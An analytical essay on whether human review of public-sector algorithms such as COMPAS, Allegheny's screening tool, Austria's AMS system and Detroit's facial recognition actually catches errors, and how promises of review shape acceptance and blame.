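Reviewers could also concentrate on cases where the algorithm is most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, the algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. Suppose it marks 200 claims as uncertain, and these include 60 of the errors. If the reviewer checks only those 200, she corrects 18 errors and creates seven, so the total falls to 89. When she reviewed everything, it rose to 115. Her skill has not changed, but errors make up 30% of the cases she sees instead of 10%.

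German banks do something similar with consumer loans. For *Crediting Humans* (2025), a study from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts at banks and other organisations after a roundtable with 13 participants. The banks' software shows a green light if staff should generally approve the loan and a red one if they should reject it. A yellow light means the system has no clear answer, and a risk analyst then reviews the application largely independently of its recommendation. Züger and colleagues recommend that designers consider this mechanism more often, but they did not measure whether it improved decisions.

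Sterz and colleagues describe a related design, in which a system gives a single answer when its confidence is high and a short list when its confidence is low. In some experiments, decisions on certain tasks were more accurate when people could choose only from the list.

This remedy misses the mistakes a system makes with confidence. In the made-up example, 40 errors never reach the reviewer. One bank adviser told Züger and colleagues about a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension started. He had enough money to cover the gap, but the system would have registered no income and recommended refusal. He needed someone who understood his situation and could overrule the recommendation, but a yellow light might never have appeared.

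A public body that let the computer decide all high-confidence cases would also leave most people with a solely automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. It could check a sample of those decisions afterwards, but the EDPS points out that sampling finds errors only after they may have done harm, and may miss errors in unselected cases.

### Written reasons for overrides

A duty to explain overrides in writing can discourage sound overrides as well as careless ones. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an official who suspects an error but can't say exactly why may accept the output to avoid filing a report. They did not test this hypothesis.

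Disagreeing with RisCanvi takes more effort than agreeing, because an official can confirm its estimate by pressing a button but a different person has to validate any change. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. The second figure covers only high-risk ratings, so it doesn't show how often officials should have disagreed overall. The extra validation step may not explain the low rate of disagreement, since Allegheny's screeners also needed a supervisor's approval to override a score and still rejected many faulty ones.

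The same problem could arise with Avola. According to the city's public register of algorithms, caseworkers have discretion over the final decision. De Troya and colleagues brought together eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to map how the city governs the tool. They identified dangers that the register did not reveal, including the denial of benefits and people's inability to contest wrong decisions.

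If caseworkers had to justify disagreeing with Avola but not agreeing with it, they might avoid disagreeing, and would then have little discretion in practice. The study does not test this, because the municipal participants it describes governed or managed the tool and did not decide claims with it. An agency could reduce this risk by asking for reasons for a random sample of all decisions, so that officials could not avoid the paperwork by agreeing.

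### The conditions for effective review in one working day

Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer is effective only if she has the power to change the outcome, enough information to recognise a problem, control over her own attention and actions, and intentions that fit her role. The EDPS builds on this list with duties for the employer, such as giving reviewers enough time and decent working conditions, and making sure they need not fear consequences for overriding the system.

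A caseworker who can override a computer's recommendation to refuse a benefit claim has real power only if her manager lets her use it. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were officially allowed to change the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

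To judge the recommendation, the caseworker must find out which income figure the computer used and compare it with the payslips. She also needs to understand the system, but many people who work with such tools do not. Züger and colleagues found that bank staff often called their system AI, although managers explained that it followed simple rules, and that even some experts greatly overestimated what it could do.

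By the thirtieth claim, the caseworker is tired and has seen a long run of sound recommendations. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably. She may also be less willing to override the system if her manager judges her by the number of claims she closes, because an override takes longer. According to the EDPS, such targets led many Robodebt staff to process debt notices without properly reviewing them. Züger and colleagues found that bonuses, promotion rules and fear of punishment for mistakes can influence bank staff in similar ways.

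A training course would improve this caseworker's knowledge, but she would still have the same manager, 12 minutes and target. That may help explain why remedies tried one at a time have uneven results.

The conditions may still be hard to meet, even in a well-run office. "Enough information" has to include enough to recognise a wrong output, and the experiments suggest that people often can't recognise one even when they have time and want to. Sterz and colleagues derived their conditions from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, and did not measure how many errors a reviewer who met them would catch.

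Most evidence from public agencies concerns review that lacks adequate training, explanations or design. EDPS describes judges and police officers in the Basque Country who often had too little training to interpret a risk score for domestic violence. It also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the same kind of risk, which found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Neither case compares review before and after an attempt to improve it.

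The studies that support training, explanations and having reviewers decide before they see the algorithm's advice tested clinicians or lay volunteers, or used industrial tasks, and the yellow light comes from banks. Allegheny's experience supports giving officials access to the full file. The Colorado trial's results are encouraging for teams that discuss a case with a score in front of them, though the trial did not test the discussion itself.

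### Planning for reviewers who fail

Writing alone in 2023, Laux proposed to start from the assumption that reviewers may be biased, mistaken or self-interested. He took the idea of institutionalised distrust from democratic theory, which holds that people have better reason to trust a government whose institutions expect officials to fail and guard against it. EDPS summarises his six principles:

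- The organisation justifies its use of the system in a detailed report.
- Supervisors serve limited terms or rotate.
- Several people or bodies take part in decisions.
- Each body has a narrow mandate.
- People can challenge the results in court.
- The organisation discloses how oversight works, including the results of any tests of its performance.

Institutionalised distrust does not depend on any one reviewer being reliable. Two people who judge a claim separately may catch an error that one of them would have missed. The second reviewer adds less if both have seen the same misleading score, because they are then likely to make the same mistake. The EDPS warns that the approach may also fail where the organisation's own norms are biased, and Laux accepts that it would not remove all risk from AI systems.

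The law could also require reviewers to be free of automation bias. The EU's AI Act mentions only awareness of the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the Act also requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely.

Proving a breach would be hard. One wrong decision is rarely enough, because an official can make a mistake without deferring to the computer. Repeating the review as an experiment would usually be too expensive, and researchers may not develop a reliable standard test for automation bias. An expert could examine what information reviewers received and when they made each decision. If an official had approved 40 refusals in ten minutes, for example, it would be difficult to argue that she had studied each file.

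A strict duty could also encourage providers to design systems that officials overrule too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards under the AI Act should instead refer to the latest research, perhaps through a checklist of known causes and remedies. The best standard might require testing each review arrangement, but they doubt that lawmakers and standards bodies would impose such a costly duty on every high-risk system. They add that even if the Act's requirements were met, a decision could still count as solely automated under the GDPR if the system's output had effectively determined it.

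### Why Green doubts that review can be fully repaired

Green gives two reasons to doubt that review can be repaired, and neither depends on how badly agencies run it today. One is that it is harder to judge whether an algorithm's prediction is accurate than to make a prediction oneself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working well. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote, in a passage that EDPS quotes.

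This argument is strong where the reviewer and the algorithm use the same facts. It fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people with AI did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better than people. But a reviewer does not always have to repeat the algorithm's work to check it. A caseworker can notice that the computer used the wrong payslip without being better than the computer at calculating benefits. Better design can help her by showing the computer's inputs next to the original documents. It can do much less for a bail judge who has to improve on a model that ranks defendants by risk better than she does.

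Green's other reason is that mandates call for both consistent rules and individual discretion. Discretion at the German banks helped some applicants and hurt others. In one case, an employee's support helped parents on parental leave get a home loan through a manual process. But an adviser also described colleagues who turned down sound applications because the bank had once suffered a default in the same business sector.

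The conflict hardly arises where the law sets a definite answer, such as how much income a claimant may have in a given month, because correctly overriding the algorithm means applying the rule. It is much harder to avoid when officials must decide whether a child is being neglected or how much blame an offender deserves. For tasks without a clear right answer, EDPS recommends giving reviewers criteria for judging whether a decision is good. These criteria should make reviewers more consistent but leave them somewhat less discretion.

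## How the promise of human review wins acceptance for an algorithm

Unreliable human review lets errors through. Green argues that the promise of review also does harm, because it leads people to accept algorithms they would otherwise have resisted or insisted on improving.

Suppose a council wants to buy software that scores benefit claims for fraud. Residents object that it will flag innocent people. An official answers that a caseworker will make every decision. The objection loses force and the council buys the software, but the caseworkers miss most of its mistakes and innocent people lose their benefits. Each step is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

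| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People object to the algorithm | Complaints, lawsuits or public comments that show what they object to |
| An official answers that a human decides | Statements, rulings or laws that cite human review in the algorithm's defence |
| The objection loses force | Signs that people changed their minds because of that answer |
| The agency adopts or keeps the algorithm | A comparison with what would have happened without the promise |
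| The flaws remain | A count of the errors that get past reviewers |

Green documents the objections and the official answers well, but he offers much less evidence that those answers changed anyone's mind or any agency's decision. The studies of reviewers address whether flaws remain, and their results differ from one office to another.

### What the Wisconsin court decided

Green's most detailed example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which rated him at high risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violence.

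The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

In *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), argued that any use of COMPAS at sentencing violated the constitutional right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. Loomis objected that he could not check the score's accuracy because the vendor kept its method secret, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

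Human discretion was only part of the court's answer. The court responded to the secrecy objection by saying that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that appeared in the report, and could argue that other information showed the score was wrong. That power is limited, because a defendant can confirm that the police have arrested him 12 times but can't find out how much those arrests add to his score. The court responded to the objection about sex by holding that including it made the predictions more accurate.

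Judicial discretion mattered most in answering the objection that COMPAS scores describe groups rather than individuals. COMPAS compares a defendant with people who have similar histories, so it can identify a high-risk group but not which of its members will reoffend. The court accepted that a sentence determined by such a score might not count as individualized, but concluded that this problem did not arise as long as judges weighed the score with everything else they knew about the defendant.

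The court had other worries about COMPAS. Nobody had tested its accuracy on Wisconsin's population. A 2007 review for California's prison system had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, although a 2010 study found it reliable overall. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high risk than White ones, which the vendor disputed. The court therefore required every report with a COMPAS score to warn judges about five things:

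- The vendor keeps secret how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin, and its users must keep checking its accuracy as populations change.
- Its developers made it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

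These warnings leave trial judges to evaluate the scientific reliability of the research on COMPAS, which the Supreme Court said it was in no position to do. A trial judge with a full day of hearings is unlikely to be better placed. Even after reading that a score may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders, she does not know by how much, or whether it does so for the man in front of her.

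Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the ruling but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from the vendor. She wanted judges who consider a score to explain on the record its relevance, strengths and weaknesses. The majority required them only to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence.

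The new safeguard had not protected Loomis either, because the five warnings did not yet exist when he was sentenced. His judge had seen only the report's advice about what the scores were for. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence anyway, because the judge said he would have imposed exactly the same one without COMPAS.

Accounts of the ruling stressed different points. The vendor, equivant, subtitled its announcement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", though it also quoted the condition that judges observe the court's limits and cautions. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) led with the court's concerns and the required warnings. Both accounts were accurate, and a county deciding whether to keep the tool could have found support in either.

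### Could a score inform a sentence without determining it?

Green thinks the court contradicted itself. It praised risk assessments for improving sentencing, then approved this one because it had not affected the sentence. Green argues that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so judges have no reason to look at one that isn't allowed to change any.

This is a contradiction only if "determine" means making any difference to the result. A score that never made a difference would be useless for choosing sentences, however much it reassured the judge. But "determine" could also mean settling the result alone, and a score can make a difference without doing that.

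Suppose a man is convicted of burglary, and his offence and record would justify either a year in jail or probation with strict supervision. The judge leans towards jail, sees a low risk score and chooses probation. The score changed the outcome but did not settle it alone, because the judge could also defend probation on the other facts. In a more serious case, the same low score would make no difference.

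Much of the opinion fits this second meaning. The court allowed judges to use COMPAS as one relevant factor when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and setting conditions such as drug tests or electronic monitoring. A score that never changed a decision could hardly help with any of these. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack distinguished considering a score, which means weighing it with other factors, from relying on it, which means depending on it. A score can sometimes change a judge's decision even when the judge only considers it.

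So a score can properly inform a judge without determining the sentence, and the general rule in *Loomis* is coherent. Green's charge is stronger against how the court applied the rule. The court approved the use of COMPAS after finding that the judge had given it "little or no weight", so it never had to decide whether a sentence changed by the score would be fair.

The rule is also very hard to enforce. Loomis's judge said the score had made no difference to the sentence, but only after Loomis had challenged it. He may well have been right, but he could also have been sincerely mistaken, since participants in Green and Chen's loan experiment gave more weight to risk after seeing a score and seemed not to notice. The court assured Loomis that a human had decided his sentence, but nobody could check how much the score had influenced the judge.

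### Allegheny County's "full discretion"

Agencies make the same argument outside court. Critics worried that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool would decide which families the county investigates. In 2019 documents that Green quotes, the county's Department of Human Services replied that the tool did not "in any way" dictate decisions and that supervisors had "full discretion" over them. It also claimed that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects", because workers were willing to use their discretion.

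The statement about discretion was broadly true, since staff often departed from the high-risk flag. But the phrase "in any way" goes too far, because a default that someone must override influences what happens.

Workers' willingness to override the algorithm supports the claim about adverse effects only if they override it in the right cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues later found some evidence that they did, since screeners were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had distorted. The county used human discretion to defend its algorithm, but Allegheny is an awkward example for Green because screeners also seem to have used that discretion to catch some of the algorithm's errors.

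The county's answer that a supervisor decides also met only some of the objections. It gives people who fear that a machine will decide reason to feel reassured, but it doesn't address a parent's objection that the county feeds jail and welfare records into a score, because the software has already used those records before the supervisor's discretion begins.

### Austria's "second opinion"

Austria's public employment service (AMS) developed a system to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the system sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances, and their group affected which support and funding they could get.

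The service praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics pointed to its limitations, it described the output as only a "second opinion" that a human had to review. Green argues that this lets an agency claim that an algorithm exceeds human abilities and then defend it on the ground that humans are in charge. Both claims can be true, since a patient may want a second opinion because the second doctor is very good. But they are hard to reconcile if the agency cites the system's precision to justify buying it, then avoids demonstrating that precision by saying the system only gives advice.

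Austria's data protection authority ruled against the public employment service's algorithm on 19 August 2020, but Green wrote in 2022 as though the service was using it. In the legal dispute that followed the ruling, a higher court overturned the Federal Administrative Court's first judgment and called for a fresh review, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025). On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court held that the algorithm did not breach the GDPR and confirmed that advisers had kept full authority over decisions.

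The court based this on what advisers were supposed to do and had the power to do. According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers interviewed each jobseeker before the assessment, were trained to judge job prospects independently, and had explicit permission to correct the algorithm's values. These conditions are much better than those of a caseworker who only clicks "approve". The reported findings do not include how often advisers corrected a value or whether their corrections were right.

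VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* and The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* both report that the employment service had to delete all the system's data before it won the case, and that the project is over. The case therefore supports only part of Green's account. The advisers' role eventually helped to win legal approval, but the assurance that a human would decide did not stop the regulator from acting against the system in 2020.

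### What people hear in "human in the loop"

Official answers like these often rely on the stock phrase "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase is misleading. They compare humanwashing to greenwashing, in which a company makes a product sound better for the environment than it is. Humanwashing means using the language of human involvement to present a system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides.

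They trace the metaphor to early research on remotely controlled machines, in which a sensor sends information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back to a motor. A human operator can join this circuit. It is a real loop because the operator's instructions change what the machine does, and the sensor then sends back the result. In everyday speech, however, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping her informed, usually without expecting her to act.

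Wilson and colleagues argue that most algorithms that inform decisions about people lack a loop in the engineering sense, because the results do not routinely return to the many places the information came from. A resident who hears that a caseworker is "in the loop" may picture someone controlling the system, when the caseworker may only receive a copy of the output. Wilson and colleagues would prefer that agencies instead describe who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether the system acts unless someone stops it or waits for an instruction.

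They suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect, they consider the claim of human oversight likely to be humanwashing. By that test, Allegheny County could cite how its screeners responded to faulty scores. Austria's employment service would need evidence beyond the training and authority that the Austrian court described.

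The paper explains how an official can mislead people by answering an objection with a literally true statement. Its argument is conceptual and includes no new data. Its evidence that human review often falls short of expectations comes from Green and from Vaccaro and colleagues, so it adds no independent support for Green's claim about what the public would have rejected without the promise of review. The comparison with greenwashing also suggests a deliberate sales technique, but an official who sincerely trusts her reviewers can mislead people just as effectively.

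### Experiments on public approval

In an online experiment published in 2021, Naomi Aoki found that people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. Officials would hope for this effect, but it may not last once people have dealt with the system or read about its mistakes.

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked UK residents to choose between systems for processing permit applications, each combining human staff with AI. The systems differed in several ways at once, including how much the staff did, how accurate and costly the system was, whether applicants could appeal, and whether a private company was involved. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices, and so compare human involvement with the others.

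The participants considered three situations: immigration visas, local parking permits where officials had little discretion, and local parking permits where they had substantial discretion. Greater human involvement made systems more acceptable in the first two. In the third, participants preferred less human involvement, perhaps because they did not want an official's mood to decide who could park. Human involvement had less influence on whether people thought a system was fair than on whether they accepted it.

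People found systems fairer and more acceptable when they were highly accurate, allowed appeals, were open about how they worked, cost less, kept applicants' data from being shared and excluded private companies. Horvath and colleagues had also expected human involvement to reduce people's dislike of bad features, such as low accuracy, but found little evidence that it did.

A hypothetical example shows why this last result matters for Green's argument. Suppose 60 per cent of people accept an accurate system with little human involvement, lower accuracy reduces acceptance by 15 points, and more human involvement raises it by 5.

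| System | Little human involvement | More human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | 65% |
| Inaccurate | 45% | 50% |

In this example, human involvement wins some support for the inaccurate system, but people mind the inaccuracy just as much, since the gap is 15 points in both columns. If the promise of review made people stop worrying about errors, the gap would be smaller in the second column. Horvath and colleagues' results look more like the table. They suggest that human involvement makes people more willing to accept a system, but that people who know about a serious flaw still count it against the system.

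The participants could compare the systems' accuracy before choosing, but a benefits claimant usually hears only that a caseworker will make the decision and may not know how accurate the system is. The features that Horvath and colleagues describe also did not include how many errors the human staff caught. The participants were therefore judging the amount of human involvement rather than its quality, and their approval cannot show whether they would have valued review that they knew to be poor.

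In the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, Horvath concluded that citizens "want working technology" and will give up heavy human supervision to get it. His co-author Susan Banducci said that people who resist new technology elsewhere in their lives prefer more human involvement. An official's promise of human review may therefore work best on the people most likely to object to an algorithm.

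Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment also chose an algorithm more often when they could adjust its recommendations, but the experiment measured the choices of the people using the algorithm, not public approval.

### Would anyone have rejected the algorithm without the promise?

Approval in a survey does not show that the promise of human review changed what a government did. Without the promise, the agency might have dropped the algorithm, improved it, or adopted it unchanged. Green's argument holds only if the agency would have dropped or improved it. If the agency would have adopted it unchanged, the promise was misleading but did not cause the harm.

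The best evidence comes from law. European law restricts solely automated decisions, so involving a human can get an algorithm past the restrictions. The Austrian court's ruling depended on the advisers' authority. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court said that due process problems would arise if a score were the determining factor in a sentence, so it made judicial discretion one of its conditions for allowing COMPAS.

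Even if Loomis had won, Wisconsin's corrections department could have kept using COMPAS scores to plan treatment and supervision. He challenged only the tool's use in sentencing, and the department had adopted it statewide in 2012.

The evidence from politics is thinner. Schmager, Grøder and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Citizens Think of AI Adoption in Public Services?*, note that citizens' concerns have halted several public AI projects. This gives officials a reason to defuse objections, but it does not show that a promise of review would have saved those projects. The Allegheny statements that Green quotes date from 2019, three years after the county began using its tool, so they cannot explain why the county adopted it, though they might help explain why the county could keep it.

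None of these sources shows that a particular agency would have rejected its algorithm had nobody promised human review. A randomised study could get closer. Researchers could give local councillors a proposal to buy a fraud score with a stated error rate, and vary only what it said about review:

- It does not mention review.
- It promises that a caseworker will make every decision.
- It makes the same promise and adds that caseworkers caught 10 per cent of the errors in a trial.
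- It makes the same promise and adds that they caught 80 per cent.

The councillors would then approve the proposal, reject it or send it back for changes. If Green is right, promising human review without saying how well it works should raise approval and reduce requests for changes, compared with not mentioning review. If this extra approval is undeserved, most of it should disappear when councillors learn that caseworkers caught only 10 per cent of the errors. If approval stayed high, councillors might value a human decision for some other reason, such as having a person to complain to.

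The study would need about 385 people for each version, or roughly 1,540 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in approval from 50 to 60 per cent at the usual significance level. Residents would be easier to recruit than councillors, but they don't make the decision, and even councillors may vote differently when real money and voters are involved.

Researchers could check the result against actual decisions. If the share of agencies using such scores rose from 20 to 40 per cent in states that passed a mandate, and from 20 to 30 per cent in states that did not, the mandate might explain the extra ten percentage points. It might also explain none of them, because legislatures may pass mandates when their agencies are already about to buy algorithms. Minutes of council meetings could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether opponents dropped their objections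 after hearing about review or had already lost the vote.

### When review deserves the acceptance it wins

Defenders of mandates can reply that there is nothing wrong with winning acceptance for a safeguard that works. If reviewers catch most of an algorithm's serious errors and overturn few of its correct outputs, people have good reason to object less, and telling them about the review is honest. On this view, the problem is false reassurance, which agencies could avoid by publishing how well their reviewers perform.

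Green responds that even a flawless reviewer cannot make an unjust system morally acceptable. He applies this argument to facial recognition, pretrial risk assessments, and predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Critics argue that some of the injustices these tools cause would persist, or even grow, if the tools made fewer mistakes.

A police force could use facial recognition to identify everyone at a protest, with officers catching the rare false match so that nobody is arrested because of mistaken identity. The police would still know every protester's name, and some people might stay at home next time. Checking matches for accuracy doesn't address the objection that the police should not be collecting those names at all. Green fears that this objection will be harder to press once a force can show that its checks work.

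This argument shows that good review does not make a system just, but that is no reason to prefer bad review. Better accuracy or a fair appeals process would also make an unjust system easier to defend, and few people would want the police to keep misidentifying protesters just to keep facial recognition unpopular. A government therefore has to treat whether a system should exist and whether its outputs are correct as separate questions. Evidence about reviewers can help only with the second.

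People will still disagree about which accurate systems are unjust. Someone who thinks the state should never detain people for what they might do will object to a pretrial score no matter how well it predicts. Someone who thinks pretrial detention is sometimes necessary may welcome an accurate score, because it could keep more low-risk defendants out of jail. Measuring how well judges correct the score would not settle their disagreement.

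## Who is held responsible, and what else human review is for

Some defenders of human oversight would keep it even if reviewers created as many errors as they corrected, because they want an official who can answer for the decision or who will consider the affected person's situation. In *Better together*, a study of fairness under the EU's AI Act, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) identify three claims for human oversight: it can reduce bias and error, make a person accountable, and bring empathy into decisions. Reviewers' uneven record weakens the first claim, but the other two need separate answers.

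### An official who can answer for the decision

Nobody can sue or discipline an algorithm, because the law does not treat it as a person. Corrêa and colleagues explain that if an official is in charge of its outputs, someone can be held liable, which can compensate victims and deter carelessness. In a talk published by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture said more broadly that a central part of the "social covenant" is the idea that somebody should be accountable for what is done to us.

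This argument is a reason to hold someone liable, but not necessarily the reviewer. A public body and a software company are legal persons, and the law can make them pay for a wrongful decision whether or not a human reviewed it. They also have more money than a caseworker and more control over the algorithm. A reviewer may not know how the algorithm produced its output, and so cannot fully explain the decision. For example, a judge who consults COMPAS can say how much weight he gave the score, but he cannot fully explain why it was high, because the vendor keeps its method secret.

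Naming a responsible human may even protect the people who had more control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame for a system's failure although they had limited control over it, which leaves the technology looking faultless. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought too much was flowing, when the reactor was losing water through a valve that had jammed open. Early headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

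Law can create the same mismatch between control and blame. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, although automation now does much of the flying. A mandate that gives a caseworker the final say over a computer's recommendation could likewise make the caseworker responsible for a decision that the computer largely controls.

Human operators are not always blamed when a system fails. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced the cause, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. Her case studies show that misplaced blame occurs, but not how often.

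### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 someone stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Robert Williams, describes in *Williams v. City of Detroit* how police wrongly arrested him for the theft. Detroit police sent a blurry image from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose facial recognition search returned an old driving licence photo of Williams. He had been nowhere near the shop. Police put his photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video, not the theft itself. A detective then obtained an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate about these weaknesses. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for 30 hours.

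The contractor, the detective and the magistrate all had a chance to stop the arrest, but none had independent evidence that Williams was the thief. The lineup added almost no evidence, because the software selects people who resemble the suspect. Williams's lawyer, Philip Mayor, told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that police had in effect used a computer "to create a rigged lineup".

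The day after the ACLU complained publicly in June 2020, the police chief, James Craig, blamed the investigators and apologised for what he called "shoddy investigative work". ClickOnDetroit's *‘Shoddy investigative work’* (2020) reports that he was considering disciplinary action. Green reports that representatives of all three companies behind the technology also blamed the people who had used it. By the following year the department had disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, and Craig told a television interviewer that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed".

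Craig's successor, James White, similarly attributed Detroit's wrongful arrests to "human error", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. At the time, the city accounted for three of the seven known cases in which facial recognition had led to a wrongful arrest.

Green holds the officers less responsible than the police chief and the vendors, who chose to use a poorly tested technology, with low accuracy on Black faces, in the US city with the largest share of Black residents. Many people opposed its use. Craig said in 2020 that the department's system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time, but he said this after the arrest, so it does not prove what he knew while the detective was investigating Williams.

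Green also attributes the match to Detroit's own system, but the ACLU and ClickOnDetroit both trace it to the State Police, so another agency shares responsibility for choosing the software. Detroit's leaders were still responsible for how their officers used the result. Williams's lawsuit alleged that the city had no policy on facial recognition when officers used it in his case and had not trained them in its dangers.

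The detective does not fit Elish's definition neatly, because he had considerable control over the investigation. He could have looked for other evidence and told the magistrate how weak the identification was. Techdirt's *Detroit PD Detective Sued For His (Second) Bogus Arrest* reports that the lawsuit linked him and a colleague to another false arrest five months earlier, involving the same software. If that is right, it counts against both the detective and the supervisors who let the practice continue.

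### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

Green would not excuse front-line staff completely. He argues their share of the blame should depend on whether the agency should have been using the algorithm, and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to oversee it effectively. Leaders who adopt a flawed algorithm without evidence that staff can oversee it should not be able to blame staff for failing.

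In the Williams case, this standard separates two tasks. The first was to judge whether the match was right. Suppose 96 of every 100 leads name the wrong person, and officers reject nine in ten of those while keeping every correct one. About ten wrong leads and four correct ones would remain, so most of the remaining suspects would be innocent even though officers had caught most of the errors. It would be unfair to punish an officer merely for finding one of those ten matches convincing.

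The other task, finding independent evidence before arresting anyone, was ordinary police work and required no special skill at comparing faces. Green accepts that the investigation could have been more thorough, so under his standard the detective can be blamed for that failure, but the department could not treat it as the whole explanation.

For other kinds of review, a useful starting point is the work of the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who organises the AI Act's oversight requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment, according to Leiden University (2026). An agency controls much of all three, so if a caseworker approves a wrong refusal because she has three minutes per file, an inquiry should also question the manager who set the pace.

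### What the Detroit settlement changed

Williams sued the city, the police chief in his official role and the detective personally (ACLU, *First Amended Complaint*, 2024), but no vendor. In June 2024, the city agreed to pay him $300,000 to settle the case (Ed White, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024). It did not admit liability.

The agreement also binds the department to detailed rules, which a court can enforce for four years. They appear in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

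- Officers may request a search only when investigating a serious violent crime or a first-degree home invasion, which would rule out a search over stolen watches.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must confirm each lead, and two commanding officers must approve in writing any arrest or warrant request based on it.
- A match and a lineup identification together do not justify an arrest. Police need additional, independent and reliable evidence.
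- Lineup witnesses must have seen the suspect in person, and police need an independent reason to include someone in the lineup.

The requirement for independent evidence probably protects people more than the extra signatures do. A second examiner looks at the same two faces and can make the same mistake, whereas phone records or DNA provide new evidence. Each lead report must also explain that if the real suspect's photo is not in the database, any match is false. An examiner who studies a false match more carefully might still not discover the error.

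Only part of the responsibility moved up to the department's leaders. Officers still face dismissal for any violation, which the rules treat as major misconduct. Leaders had to provide training and audit all arrests and warrants since 2017 that followed facial recognition leads. They must also report every week to the Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the department, on how many searches officers ran and how many leads resulted.

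The weekly reports do not have to include the number of leads that named the wrong person. An annual evaluation must cover lawsuits and the number of cases in which the technology helped, but the rules do not explicitly require an error rate there either. The board could therefore know how often police use facial recognition without knowing how often it leads them to the wrong person. The settlement places no duties on the vendors.

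### How observers divide the blame

If mandates shift blame to front-line staff, people are likely to blame an official more, and her superiors less, when a policy says she makes the final decision. Experiments on related questions have had mixed results.

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments in the United States about judges who received an algorithm's advice. Overall, blame for the judge did not shift as they had expected, whether the judge followed the advice or rejected it. Blame also did not differ significantly when the advice came from an algorithm rather than another source. This suggests that judges cannot easily avoid blame by following an algorithm's score, but also that they need not fear extra public blame for overriding one.

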